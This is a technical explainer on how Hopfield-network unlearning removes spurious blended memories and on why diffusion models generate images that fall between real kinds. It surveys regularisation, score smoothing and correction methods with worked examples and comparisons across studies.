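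A step that makes the data more probable is therefore

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\left(\langle S_iS_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle S_iS_j\rangle_{\text{model}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. The average over the data is Hebb's rule. The average over the model subtracts the correlations of states that the network produces by itself, which is unlearning. The main difference from the 1983 procedure is that these states come from noisy updates at temperature *T*, not from settling to a minimum.

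Having both terms solves the problem of when to stop. When the network's own correlations equal those of the data, the two averages cancel and the weights stop changing. Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, carried this idea back to the Hopfield network. Each step of their rule picks one stored pattern at random, lets the network settle from a random state, and applies

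$$\Delta w_{ij}=\frac{1}{\tau N}\left(x_i^\mu x_j^\mu-S_i^*S_j^*\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. They could run it indefinitely without erasing the memories. The final weights did not depend on the starting weights, or on $\tau$ as long as it was large enough.

A network can match the correlations in its training data and still produce blends. In the miniature language where "wig" and "leg" are words and "weg" and "lig" are not, one unit can represent the first letter, another the second letter, and a third whether the string is a word. If the four true combinations occur equally often, any two units agree exactly half the time, so every correlation in the data is zero. A network with all weights at zero also has zero correlations, so the gradient is zero and training stops there. That network produces all eight combinations equally often, and half of them are false, such as "weg"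 labelled as a word.

No pairwise weights among these three units can do better. As before, the remedy is a hidden unit that responds to combinations. Ackley and colleagues' machine allowed such units, with the same learning rule. For the data term, the visible units are held at a training example while the hidden units run freely.

### Blends that short chains do not reach

The average over the model covers every possible state. A network of 100 units has about $10^{30}$ states, so training has to estimate the average from a sample, usually by updating the network for a while and recording the sequence of states it visits, called a chain. A common shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts each chain at a training example and runs it for only a few updates.

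A short chain starting from a training example stays near it. Blends close to the example enter the subtracted term, so training raises their energy. A distant blend enters the term only if the chain reaches it, which energy barriers usually prevent.

The majority vote of three patterns shows how high such a barrier is. To get from the first memory to the blend, the network must flip the quarter of its units where the other two patterns outvote the first. Two thirds of the way along this path, the overlaps with the three patterns are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the energy per unit has risen from −1/2 to −1/3. In a network of 1,000 units, the total rise is about 167. The probability of a state falls by a factor of $e^{1/T}$ for every unit of energy, and *T* must be below 1 for this network to hold memories, so a chain of a few updates practically never crosses the barrier.

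The blend then does not contribute to the subtracted term, although a longer run or a different cue could reach it. Training raises the blend's energy only through changes made for other states. The network can also look well trained by this measure, because the chains keep returning to the data.

Random starts avoid this failure because they do not depend on escaping from a memory. Serricchio and colleagues cite a similar rule that starts from noisy copies of the training examples, and report that it appears to leave the memories with smaller basins of attraction (the sets of cues that lead to them) than their own rule does. Missed blends could explain this difference, but they do not test whether they are the cause. However, random starts rarely find stable states with small basins.

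### Unlearning without sampling

Gradient descent can also produce unlearning when the loss never refers to a spurious state. Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming*, asked for weights that reproduce each stored pattern from itself and added a penalty on large weights. For symmetric weights and patterns with an average of zero at each unit, their loss is

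$$L=\frac1M\sum_{\mu}\sum_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j^\mu-x_i^\mu\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2$$

Without the penalty, this is essentially the loss that the delta rule reduces. The problem separates into independent directions, which are the eigenvectors of the data's correlation matrix. Let $\omega$ be the eigenvalue of one direction, a measure of how much the patterns vary along it, and let *s* be the support that the weights give it. The part of the loss that depends on *s* is $\omega(s-1)^2+\lambda s^2$, and its minimum is at

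$$s=\frac{\omega}{\omega+\lambda}$$

Hebb's rule would make the support proportional to $\omega$. Here it levels off at 1 once $\omega$ is much larger than $\lambda$, so common directions no longer dominate. Agliari and colleagues proved that the resulting weights are the Hebbian weights after unlearning for a time of exactly $1/\lambda$ on their scale.

A stronger penalty therefore means less unlearning. Unlearning suppresses the dominant directions relative to the rest, which requires the network to fit the weak directions closely, and a penalty on the weights prevents that.

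Stopping early has a similar effect. With no penalty and weights that start at zero, gradient descent gives each direction the support

$$s(t')=1-e^{-2\omega t'}$$

after a training time $t'$. At first this is close to $2\omega t'$, which is Hebb's rule. Strong directions then level off near 1 while weak ones are still growing, so longer training means more unlearning. The match with the penalised solution is only approximate, but Agliari and colleagues found that the two networks recalled patterns about equally well on random patterns, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The best stopping time grows only logarithmically with the unlearning time. For random patterns in their experiment, it roughly doubles, from 1.2 to 2.6, when the unlearning time rises from 10 to 100.

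### Two patterns that agree at three quarters of their units

A small example shows what this does to two similar memories. Fachechi and colleagues write the weights after unlearning time *t* as

$$w_{ij}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{\mu,\nu}x_i^\mu\left[(1+t)(I+tC)^{-1}\right]_{\mu\nu}x_j^\nu$$

where *C* is the table of overlaps between the stored patterns and *I* is the identity matrix. At *t* = 0, this is Hebb's rule. For two patterns with an overlap of 0.5,

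$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.5 for the sum of the two patterns, which contains what they share, and 0.5 for their difference. In general, a direction with eigenvalue *c* gets the support

$$\frac{(1+t)\,c}{1+tc}$$

At *t* = 10, the support is 11 × 1.5/16 ≈ 1.03 for the shared direction and 11 × 0.5/6 ≈ 0.92 for the differing direction.

| Unlearning time | Shared direction | Differing direction |
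|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

These numbers are also the fields that keep each memory stable. When the network is in the first pattern, the field is 1.5 on units where the two patterns agree and 0.5 where they differ, so the units that differ are the easiest to flip. After an unlearning time of 10, their field is 0.92, nearly as strong as the field on the other units.

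The factor 1 + *t* keeps the weights from shrinking. Without it, the two strengths at *t* = 10 would be only 0.094 and 0.083. A network without noise would behave the same with or without the factor, because only the sign of each field matters, but if the factor were missing, even a little noise would overwhelm the memories. Fachechi and colleagues interpret the factor as reinforcement of the real memories, which accompanies the removal of spurious ones in their model.

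The formula depends only on the overlaps between stored patterns, which limits what it can remove. If the patterns are exactly orthogonal, *C* is the identity matrix and the factor in square brackets is 1 at every *t*. The weights then never change, so the majority vote of three such patterns stays as stable as under Hebb's rule. Random patterns in a large, lightly loaded network are nearly orthogonal, so the same is true of them to a good approximation. Agliari and colleagues write that dreaming ultimately removes mixtures of independent patterns if the load is not too high, but their formula does not do this at very low loads. The 1983 procedure can act on such a mixture directly, because the network settles into it.

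The equivalence with gradient descent is therefore exact for the closed formula but only approximate for the original procedure. Both even out how strongly the network supports different directions, but only a method that samples the network's own states can detect a blend that causes no error on the training patterns.

### More memories per unit

Most studies measure the benefit of unlearning by how many patterns per unit the network can store. The theoretical maximum for symmetric weights is 1.

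Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, examined a version that replaces settled states with correlations at a high temperature, where the network wanders and does not stay in any memory. If *J* is the matrix of Hebbian weights, their approximation to the new weights is

$$J'=J-\varepsilon\,(I-\gamma J)^{-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the inverse of that temperature. For small $\gamma$ and the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the result is proportional to $(2+\alpha)J-J^2$, where $\alpha$ is the number of patterns per unit. For the two overlapping patterns above, in a network so large that $\alpha$ is negligible, the shared and differing directions both get a relative strength of 0.75. A single subtraction thus equalises them completely.

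| Method | Patterns per unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule | 0.138 | Calculation |
| 1983 procedure, stopped in time (Benedetti and colleagues) | about 0.59 | Simulation |
| Subtraction of the strongest eigenvector (same source) | 0.55 to 0.57 | Simulation |
| Closed formula at *t* = 1 (Fachechi and colleagues) | about 0.4 | Calculation |
| Closed formula at *t* = 5 (same source) | about 0.8 | Calculation |
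| Daydreaming (Serricchio and colleagues) | up to 1 | Simulation |
| High-temperature correlations, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\gamma=0.4$ (Takeuchi and colleagues) | about 0.272 | Calculation |
| The same with the best settings | about 0.4 | Calculation |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Benedetti and colleagues require every unit of every memory to be stable, while the calculations allow a few errors. The calculations also assume a symmetry that can fail at low temperature. Fachechi and colleagues attribute to this assumption their calculated capacity of 1.07 for very long unlearning, which exceeds the theoretical maximum. Takeuchi and colleagues warn that the same problem could shift their estimate of 0.272, and that capacity is highly sensitive to the choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$.

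A network with a high capacity can also have poor recall. In the limit of endless unlearning, the closed formula stores almost one pattern per unit, but Serricchio and colleagues point out that the basins of attraction shrink to nothing as the load approaches 1. The network then recognises a perfect copy of a memory but cannot repair a damaged one. With their own rule, the network could still recall memories almost perfectly from some range of damaged cues at every load below 1.

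None of these capacities measures how many blends remain. Takeuchi and colleagues started each simulation at the stored pattern and checked whether the network stayed there. Where recall was good, the results agreed reasonably well with the theory, and Takeuchi and colleagues interpret this agreement as a sign that unlearning suppresses spurious memories. But a stored pattern can be stable while a blend is also stable, so the test mainly measures the reduction in cross-talk.

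### When the blend is the right answer

All these methods assume that the network should recall the stored patterns, but the training items are often only noisy examples of an underlying pattern. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) used Hebb's rule to train networks on many distorted versions of a pattern, but never on the pattern itself. The unseen pattern became stable, much like the dog prototype in McClelland and Rumelhart's simulation. This could happen even when the number of examples far exceeded the network's capacity, and the pattern's basin of attraction grew as the examples became more numerous and more alike.

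This stable pattern is a spurious state by the usual definition, but because it blends several examples, it is closer to the truth than any single example in the training set. If each example has 10% of its units wrong, a majority vote of three examples has only 2.8% wrong, and a vote of five has 0.9%.

Agliari and colleagues distinguish blends of examples of the same hidden pattern, which help the network generalise, from blends of examples of different patterns, which do not. Moderate unlearning can remove the harmful blends and keep the useful ones. Examples of one hidden pattern have much in common, so the direction they share levels off in strength early, while the directions in which they differ stay weak for longer.

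The formula for two patterns also shows when this protection ends. If there are twenty examples with 10% errors and no other hidden patterns, any two examples have an overlap of about 0.64. Under Hebb's rule, the shared direction then has a strength of about 13.2 and the differing directions 0.36. At a unit where one example is wrong and the other nineteen are right, the average of the examples is 0.9 towards the truth, and the faulty example deviates from that average by 1.9 the opposite way. The network keeps the error only if 1.9 times the differing strength exceeds 0.9 times the shared strength, which becomes true at an unlearning time of about 2.4. With three examples, this time is about 0.34.

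After that time, each example is a stable state with its errors intact, and nearby cues can settle into it instead of the hidden pattern. This happens because the loss is lowest when the network reproduces every example as given. Penalising the weights or stopping training early limits the effect.

Agliari and colleagues tested this with ten hidden patterns in a network of 200 units, again with 10% errors in the examples. With very little unlearning, the hidden patterns interfered with one another and the network recovered none of them reliably. With three examples of each pattern, long unlearning made the network settle closer to a training example than to the hidden pattern, which they classify as overfitting. With six examples of each, this did not happen at any unlearning time they tried. On handwritten digits, where they used the average of each class as the hidden pattern, recovery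 was best at an intermediate unlearning time.

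## Generated images that fall between real kinds

A penalty on large weights can stop an associative memory from storing the errors in its training examples, but it can also make image generators produce more blends of separate kinds of image. Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. These models smooth over the gaps between separate kinds of image, so a sample can end up in a gap.

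### From noise to an image

Training starts with real images, each a long list of numbers $x_0$, and adds random noise to them. In one common version,

$$x_t=x_0+\sqrt t\,z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number for each entry and $t$ is the variance of the noise. With a small $t$ the image looks grainy, and with a large $t$ nothing in it is recognisable. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and its loss is the squared error of its guess at the noise. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best guess corresponds to an average over all of them, with more weight on the likelier ones.

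That average also gives the score function, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy images. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, writes it for a single number as

$$s_t(x)=\frac{\hat x_t(x)-x}{t}$$

where $\hat x_t(x)$ is the average clean value given the noisy value $x$. The score points towards values that are more common at that noise level. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows

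$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\tfrac12\,s_t(x)$$

backwards from a large $t$ to zero. If the score is exact at every noise level, the results have the same distribution as the data.

In this field, a hallucination is a generated sample outside the support of the real data, where the data density is zero or negligible. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) introduced this definition, and *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses it for video. The definition does not depend on the text prompt, so a six-fingered hand is a hallucination even if it matches the prompt, whereas putting the right colour on the wrong object is usually a binding error.

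### A jump that the network smooths out

Suppose the data consist of just two points, −1 and 1. The average clean value is then

$$\hat x_t(x)=\tanh(x/t)$$

The same function determined when two memories merge under the softmax energy, with $1/\beta$ in place of the noise variance $t$. The distribution of noisy data likewise has two separate peaks only when $t$ is below 1. At $t=0.01$, the score is about −94 at $x=-0.02$ and +94 at $x=0.02$, so a sample slightly off centre moves quickly to the nearer data point. As $t$ falls further, the jump from negative to positive scores becomes larger and narrower.

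A network with limited weights can only produce a limited slope, but the slope of the true score at the centre grows roughly as $1/t^2$ as $t$ shrinks. Real clusters have some width, which keeps the slope finite, though it can still be very large. Training also does little to make the network copy the jump, because at $t=0.01$ the centre is ten standard deviations from both data points. Practically no training example falls there, so errors there have almost no effect on the loss.

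Chen fitted small ReLU networks to this score with weight decay. They learned something close to

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}-(x+1)/t & \text{if } x\le-1+\delta\\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\dfrac xt & \text{in between}\\[6pt] -(x-1)/t & \text{if } x\ge1-\delta\end{cases}$$

The network is accurate near each data point and replaces the jump with a straight line. Stronger weight decay makes $\delta$ smaller, which makes the line longer and flatter. In such networks, weight decay effectively penalises bending, measured by $\int|f''(x)|\,dx$. Chen proves that when $\delta=\kappa\sqrt t$ for a suitable constant $\kappa$, this function bends almost as little as any function with a comparably small loss.

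With $t=0.01$ and $\kappa=2$, $\delta$ is 0.2. At $x=0.4$, the true score is 60, but the smoothed score is 10. A sample there moves too slowly to reach the data point at 1 before the noise reaches zero, so it stops at 0.5. Every sample that starts this last stage between −0.8 and 0.8 ends between the two data points.

These formulas also show that a network can have a low training loss and still generate samples between the data points. If the last stage starts from correctly distributed noisy data, $\kappa=3$ leaves about 0.13% of samples between the points, and $\kappa=2$ leaves about 2.3%. The loss is about 0.0002 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, on a scale where a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.

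### Clusters, shapes and hands

Aithal and colleagues were the first to study this effect systematically, and they call it mode interpolation. A mode is a region of high probability, such as a cluster. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three equally likely clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then generated 100 million samples. If the model had matched the true distribution, fewer than one sample on average would lie more than six standard deviations from the centre of its cluster. The model placed samples throughout the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data, with fewer samples further from the clusters.

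More training data reduced the number of blends. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. They also found fewer blends when the model removed the noise in more steps.

The best evidence that the learned score causes the blends comes from replacing it. For these clusters the true score has a formula, and when Aithal and colleagues generated samples with it, they found no blends. Since only the score had changed, the errors must come from what the network learned, not from the sampling method.

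A repeat of the experiment used 25 clusters in a square grid and 100,000 training points. The blends appeared between nearest neighbours. Rotating the grid into a diamond put diagonal neighbours on the same horizontal line, and no blends appeared between them. A variational diffusion model, which has a different design, produced fewer blends but did not eliminate them.

A blend of images can look quite different from an average of their pixels. Aithal and colleagues made 5,000 training images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared at most once per image, with a probability of one half. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice, for example one square near the top and another near the bottom. Both squares were solid, whereas averaging the pixels would have made them faint.

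Aithal and colleagues therefore examined activity in the narrowest layer of the network. In a two-dimensional map of this activity, images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This suggests that the model interpolates in its internal code and then turns the result into definite shapes, as an autoencoder can decode the average of two stored codes into a plausible photograph. The map is weaker evidence than the results of replacing the score, because methods that flatten many dimensions into two can distort distances.

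For a more realistic test, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of fully visible hands against a white background. The model still generated some hands with missing or extra fingers, including some with six to eight fingers, so this error can occur even when no fingers are hidden in the training images. They treat an extra finger as the equivalent of a second square. But no one knows the true score for photographs of hands, so they could not replace the learned score with it to see whether the extra fingers disappeared.

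### Weight penalties and small training sets

In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) varied the smoothness of the score directly. They used three clusters at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and added a penalty on the squared weights. Some samples fell between the clusters even without the penalty. As they strengthened it, the learned score became smoother and more samples fell between the clusters.

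Weight decay makes generated images more likely to fall between real kinds, although in the small models of superposition it could reduce false features by removing features altogether. The score can change steeply between two clusters only if the weights are large, and weight decay shrinks large weights. Because training examples almost never fall in the gap between clusters, shrinking these weights barely increases the loss.

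Reducing the amount of training data, like strengthening the penalty, made the score smoother and increased the number of blends. Bhosale and colleagues confirmed in images of shapes that less data leads to more blends. With the full training set, 29.5% of generated images broke the rules. The rate rose to 55% with three quarters of the data, 57% with half, and 90% with a quarter. These rates are much higher than the 5% that Aithal and colleagues found, partly because the rules also prohibited missing shapes and shapes in the wrong column.

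Bhosale and colleagues support their explanation with a lower bound on the model's density outside the support. Let $x$ be a point at a distance $d$ from the support, and let $C_b$ be the lowest density that the model gives any point of the support. Then, close to the support,

$$p_\theta(x)\ge C_b\exp\!\left(-Sd-\frac L2d^2\right)$$

Here $S$ is the largest size of the score near the data, and $L$ is the score's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score can change with position. The proof tracks the log density from the nearest point of the support out to $x$. $S$ limits how quickly the log density can fall at the start, and $L$ limits how much faster it can fall along the way.

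As stated, the term with $L$ adds nothing, because $S$ already limits the score along the whole path and so guarantees a higher minimum density of $C_be^{-Sd}$. The proof is more useful if $S$ is only the size of the score at the nearest point of the support. If that size is 20 and $x$ is 0.1 away, the density at $x$ is at least 8% of $C_b$ when $L=100$, but the minimum drops to 0.09% when $L=1000$. A smooth score therefore guarantees some density outside the support. A steeper score allows a lower density there, but the bound doesn't show that the density will fall.

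Bhosale and colleagues estimated how far the learned score was from the true one on photographs of hands. This error explained 44% of the variation in the number of faulty images. The result supports a link between score error and faulty images beyond artificial clusters, although the estimate of the true score is indirect.

### Discarding unstable samples

One way to reduce blends is to leave the model alone and discard its faulty images. At each step, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the final image. Near a data cluster, these predictions settle down. In a gap, the predicted value depends steeply on the current position, so small movements can make it swing from one cluster towards another. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of the predictions over *n* steps,

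$$\mathrm{Hal}(x)=\frac1n\sum_t\left(\hat x_0^{(t)}-\bar x_0\right)^2$$

where $\bar x_0$ is the mean prediction over those steps, and discarded the samples with the highest variance.

This filter removed 95% of the faulty shape images and kept 95% of the valid ones. If 5% of the images were faulty at the start, it would discard about one image in ten, and about 0.3% of those left would be faulty. It performed similarly on the artificial clusters, but on hands it removed 80% of the faulty images and kept only 81% of the valid ones. The range of steps also matters. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 or so for single numbers but a much earlier range for shapes.

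The filter did much worse on images in a later comparison, *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025). They searched for the filter's best settings and discarded the 10% of images with the highest variance. This removed 18% of the faulty images on the same kind of shapes, 12% on a variant with only one type of shape per image, and 9% on hands. Discarding 10% of images at random would remove about 10% of the faulty ones. On the grid of clusters, the filter still worked well, removing 35% to 71% of blends when it discarded 5% of the samples. Triaridis and colleagues generated their images in only 25 or 50 steps, which may have left too few predictions for the variance to be informative. They did not test this explanation.

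Filtering becomes more important when developers train models on generated images. Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each only on the previous model's output. The share of images with repeated shapes grew rapidly, and by the twentieth generation the 25 clusters in the grid had almost merged into one. Filtering by variance before each round slowed the deterioration.

Retraining a model on its own outputs can reduce errors if a reliable check removes the faulty ones first. Bhosale and colleagues trained a model on synthetic pictures of playing cards, used exact rules to reject faulty outputs, added the valid ones to the original data and trained again. The rate of faulty cards fell from 8.0% to 1.1% over six rounds. Unlike the procedure that led to collapse, theirs used a more reliable check and kept the original images.

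### Making the score steeper

Other corrections try to restore the jump that the network has smoothed out. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, do this during generation. For a single number, they replace the learned score with

$$s(x)-\alpha\,s''(x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The score has a negative peak on one side of a gap and a positive peak on the other. The second derivative is positive at the negative peak and negative at the positive peak, so subtracting it makes both peaks larger. This strengthens the push out of the gap and has almost no effect near the clusters, where the score is nearly a straight line.

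For images, Chandran and colleagues replace the second derivative with the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in every direction. They estimate it by moving the noisy image slightly back and forth along three random directions, which requires six extra runs of the network at each corrected step. Correcting 200 of 1,000 steps therefore raises the total from 1,000 runs to 2,200.

The method reduced the number of blends among 100,000 samples from 250 to 28 for three clusters and from 1,627 to 365 for a two-dimensional grid. On images of shapes, the share with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images did not change, because the correction moved samples out of the gap between real kinds without turning them into real images.

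Dynamic guidance uses a classifier to decide where to push. At each step, the classifier identifies the most likely class $c^*$ for the current noisy image, and the sampler follows

$$s_t(x)+\lambda\,\nabla_x\log p(c^*\mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The added term steepens the score along directions that separate the classes. In one test by Triaridis and colleagues, it changed the score along a direction that turned one shape into another but had almost no effect along a direction that only moved a shape. The target can change during generation. Ordinary classifier guidance fixes it in advance, so it may demand a triangle from noise that is already turning into a square. On images with one type of shape, dynamic guidance removed 74% of the faulty images and ordinary guidance removed 11%.

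The classes used for guidance don't have to match the error exactly. For hands, Triaridis and colleagues used four classes: left and right hands, each seen from the front or back. An image with two thumbs might blend a left and a right hand, but that description doesn't fit an image with five fingers and no thumb. Guidance with these classes corrected both kinds of error and removed 45% of faulty hands, compared with 18% for ordinary guidance.

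Bhosale and colleagues instead change the training loss. They add

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\lVert J\rVert^2+\eta}\right]$$

where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the score and $\eta$ is a small constant. This term is large when the score is flat, so gradient descent makes the score steeper. Its weight increases towards the end of generation, when little noise remains. If the term is too strong, it overwhelms the ordinary loss and the number of faulty images rises again.

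The full matrix of slopes is too large to compute for images. Instead, the network predicts how much random variation each generation step should have, and the added term uses the inverse of this variance to estimate the slope. This favours smaller predicted variances, so some of the benefit could come from less random generation, with little change in the score.

With this term, the share of faulty images fell from 29.5% to 3.0% for shapes and from 22.4% to 2.3% for playing cards. Bhosale and colleagues report reductions of up to about 25%, which appears to mean percentage points. For three artificial clusters, blends fell from about 52 to 27 per million samples, and on a grid the rate fell only from 1.18% to 1.08%. In both of their tests on hands, about 5% of images were faulty with the term, but the rate without it was 11% in one test and 23% in the other.

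| Method | Faulty images of shapes removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variance filter (Aithal and colleagues) | 95% | Loses 5% of valid images |
| Variance filter (Triaridis and colleagues) | 12% to 18% | Discards 10% of all images |
| Laplacian sharpening (Chandran and colleagues) | 65% | About 2.2 times as many runs of the network; more blank images |
| Dynamic guidance (Triaridis and colleagues) | 73% to 74% | A trained classifier; about 8% more generation time on larger images |
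| Steeper score in training (Bhosale and colleagues) | 90% | Retraining or fine-tuning |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies had different rules for what counted as a faulty image, different untreated error rates and different numbers of generation steps. Fine-tuning takes less compute than full retraining but is less effective. When Bhosale and colleagues added the variance prediction to an existing model and trained only that part, the rate of faulty hands fell from 25.7% to 19.7%.

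### Fewer blends and copied images

A score can also be too steep. A network that learned the exact score of its finite training set would generate only the training images. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, attribute this to the weights that the score gives to the training images. As the noise falls, the nearest image receives almost all the weight, even if it is only slightly closer than the others, and the sample collapses onto it. They therefore smooth the score by raising a temperature. For the two data points at −1 and 1, a temperature $\tau$ changes $\tanh(x/t)$ to $\tanh(x/(\tau t))$, which widens the jump. They warn that too high a temperature can move samples away from realistic images.

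The best score function therefore changes sharply between different kinds of image and smoothly between examples of the same kind, but the training set does not label which gaps separate different kinds. A method that makes the score steeper everywhere could replace blends with copies of training images. Dynamic guidance avoids some of this risk because its classes mark the gaps in advance.

Bhosale and colleagues checked for copying with 190,000 generated pictures of chessboards. Software tested whether each board obeyed rules such as one king per side and at most eight pawns, but it could not test whether a game could reach the position. The number of valid boards absent from the training set rose from 60,842 with the ordinary model to 77,421 with the steeper score, so in this case the reduction in errors did not come only from more copying. However, more than half of the increase appeared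 when the model learned to predict the variance, before they added the steepness term. The test also counts a board as new even if it differs from a training board by only one piece.

### Tests on natural images

For ordinary photographs, no rule can automatically identify every impossible image. Studies of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, therefore use two indirect measures. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the estimated range of real images. Recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover, so it drops when the generated images are less diverse. Both measures depend on which network compares the images.

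Dynamic guidance raised precision from 0.53 to 0.77 and lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.52 when Inception was the comparison network. With CLIP, precision rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and recall stayed at 0.26. Triaridis and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can reduce diversity, and that it generated some categories too often because the classifier favours those that are easy to identify.

Bhosale and colleagues make the stronger claim that guidance causes mode collapse, in which a model generates only part of the variety in its data. They cite a recall of 0.23 for the guided model of Triaridis and colleagues, compared with 0.51 for their own method. But most of that gap comes from the starting models, since Triaridis and colleagues started from one with a recall of only 0.26 without guidance, and Bhosale and colleagues from one with 0.41. The term Bhosale and colleagues introduced raised recall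 from 0.41 to 0.51 and precision from 0.56 to 0.68.

Dynamic guidance is the only one of these corrections that its developers tried on a large text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. A language model wrote more specific versions of each prompt, such as a cat lying down or jumping for a prompt about a cat in a living room. During generation, a vision-language model repeatedly chose the version closest to the emerging image. Eighteen participants then judged images made from ten prompts, nine of them about animals. The share marked as hallucinations fell from 52.7% to 45.3%. This improvement is modest, and the experiment did not directly test score smoothing, because the more detailed prompts might have helped in other ways. Under the participants' instructions, objects missing from the picture also counted as hallucinations, so the percentages combine errors in following the prompt with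 anatomical blends.

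## New combinations as generalisation and as error

Methods that remove blends from generated images can also remove good new images, because the training set contains neither. To draw new two-sleeved shirts but no one-sleeved ones, a model has to learn which combinations are possible, even though its training examples show only some of them.

### Symbols from a network trained on digits

In *Digits that are not*, Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl (2016) produced new combinations on purpose. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and limited how many of its internal units could be active at once, so that it learned strokes and other parts that many digits share. They then gave it an image of random noise and fed each output back in as the next input until the image stopped changing. The result was often a clean symbol that looked handwritten but was not a recognisable digit.

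Kazakçı and colleagues mapped these symbols in two dimensions and found dense clusters, each of which looked like a set of variants of one invented character. The network therefore had stable states for categories that do not exist, but it had no mechanism for evaluating their value.

Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçı (2016), in *Out-of-class novelty generation*, proposed a test. They trained models only on digits and counted how many letters came out. Letters are new to the model, but people already accept them as valid symbols. To recognise them, a separate classifier learned both digits and letters. One of the scores was

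$$\tfrac12\,f+\tfrac12\,D$$

where *f* is the share of samples that the classifier called a letter with a probability above 0.95, and *D* measures how evenly the samples spread over the 26 letters.

They scored 1,000 samples from each of nearly 1,000 models. Most outputs were neither digits nor letters, even in a random selection from one of the best models. They also looked at the 20 models with the highest scores and judged that 12 produced letters, none produced digits and 8 produced noise or unrecognisable marks. This test was generous because they viewed only the 15 samples closest to each letter. The score is also generous because *D* counts the nearest letter for every sample, however poor the match, so a model with no convincing letters could still score close to 0.5.

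A network trained on digits can therefore produce valid members of a category it has never seen, but finding them required a classifier trained on letters.

Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, asked whether a model could learn all the digits and nothing else. They trained 187 autoencoders on digits and tested whether each could reproduce unseen digits and about 92,000 handwritten mathematical symbols. They allowed a total error equal to about 6% of the full brightness range per pixel.

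| Autoencoder | Digits reproduced | Symbols reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| First to reproduce nearly all digits | 99.5% | about 30% |
| Best compromise | 95% | about 10% |
| First to reject 95% of symbols | about 60% | 5% |

None of the 187 models reproduced all the digits and rejected all the symbols. This result comes from experiments on one family of models, and the percentages depend on how much error is allowed. The training loss measured only how well the models reproduced digits, so it did not penalise them for reproducing symbols too. Although reproducing a symbol is a different task from generating one, models that could reproduce many symbols also generated mostly symbols from noise. Models that rejected symbols generated mostly digits, with little variety.

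### Duplicates as a test for stable states

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, looked for stable states in diffusion models by checking for repeated outputs. If many different noise images lead to the same picture, that picture has a basin of attraction. If the model can produce endless slight variations, exact repeats should be very rare. They sorted generated samples accordingly:

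| Type of sample | Close match in the training set | Close match among other generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

A sample counted as a close match if the distance to its nearest neighbour was below a threshold. The distances fell into two groups, so the threshold was set between them.

They first tried a model with two-dimensional data, in which every training point lay on a circle of radius 1. With two training points, the generated samples gathered at those points. With nine, some gathered at new points that were not in the data. With 1,000, they spread along the circle. For unlimited data and very little noise, Pham and colleagues calculated that the energy is approximately

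$$E=(R-1)^2$$

where *R* is the distance from the centre. The energy is the same all the way around the circle, so no point on it attracts samples more than another.

With more training data, blending two examples can produce a practically valid new example instead of an error. Suppose that the valid points form a circle of radius 1, the training points are evenly spaced around it, and the model merges two neighbours into their midpoint. With two training points, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, at a distance of 1 from every valid point. With nine, the midpoint is 0.06 from the circle, and with 1,000 it is only 0.000005 away.

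This works because the circle has no gaps. If the valid points formed two separate clusters, more data would fill in each cluster, but a point midway between them would still be wrong, as in mode interpolation.

### The peak between copying and variety

Pham and colleagues then trained models on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects and photographs of churches. For each kind of image, they used 38 training-set sizes, from two images up to the full set, and generated four times as many samples as there were training images. Small training sets produced mostly memorised samples and large ones mostly generalised samples, while the share of spurious samples peaked at sizes in between.

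One spurious sample was a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set contained many shirts with two sleeves and many with none, but no match for this one. The model generated exact duplicates of the one-sleeved shirt, so it had a stable state for it.

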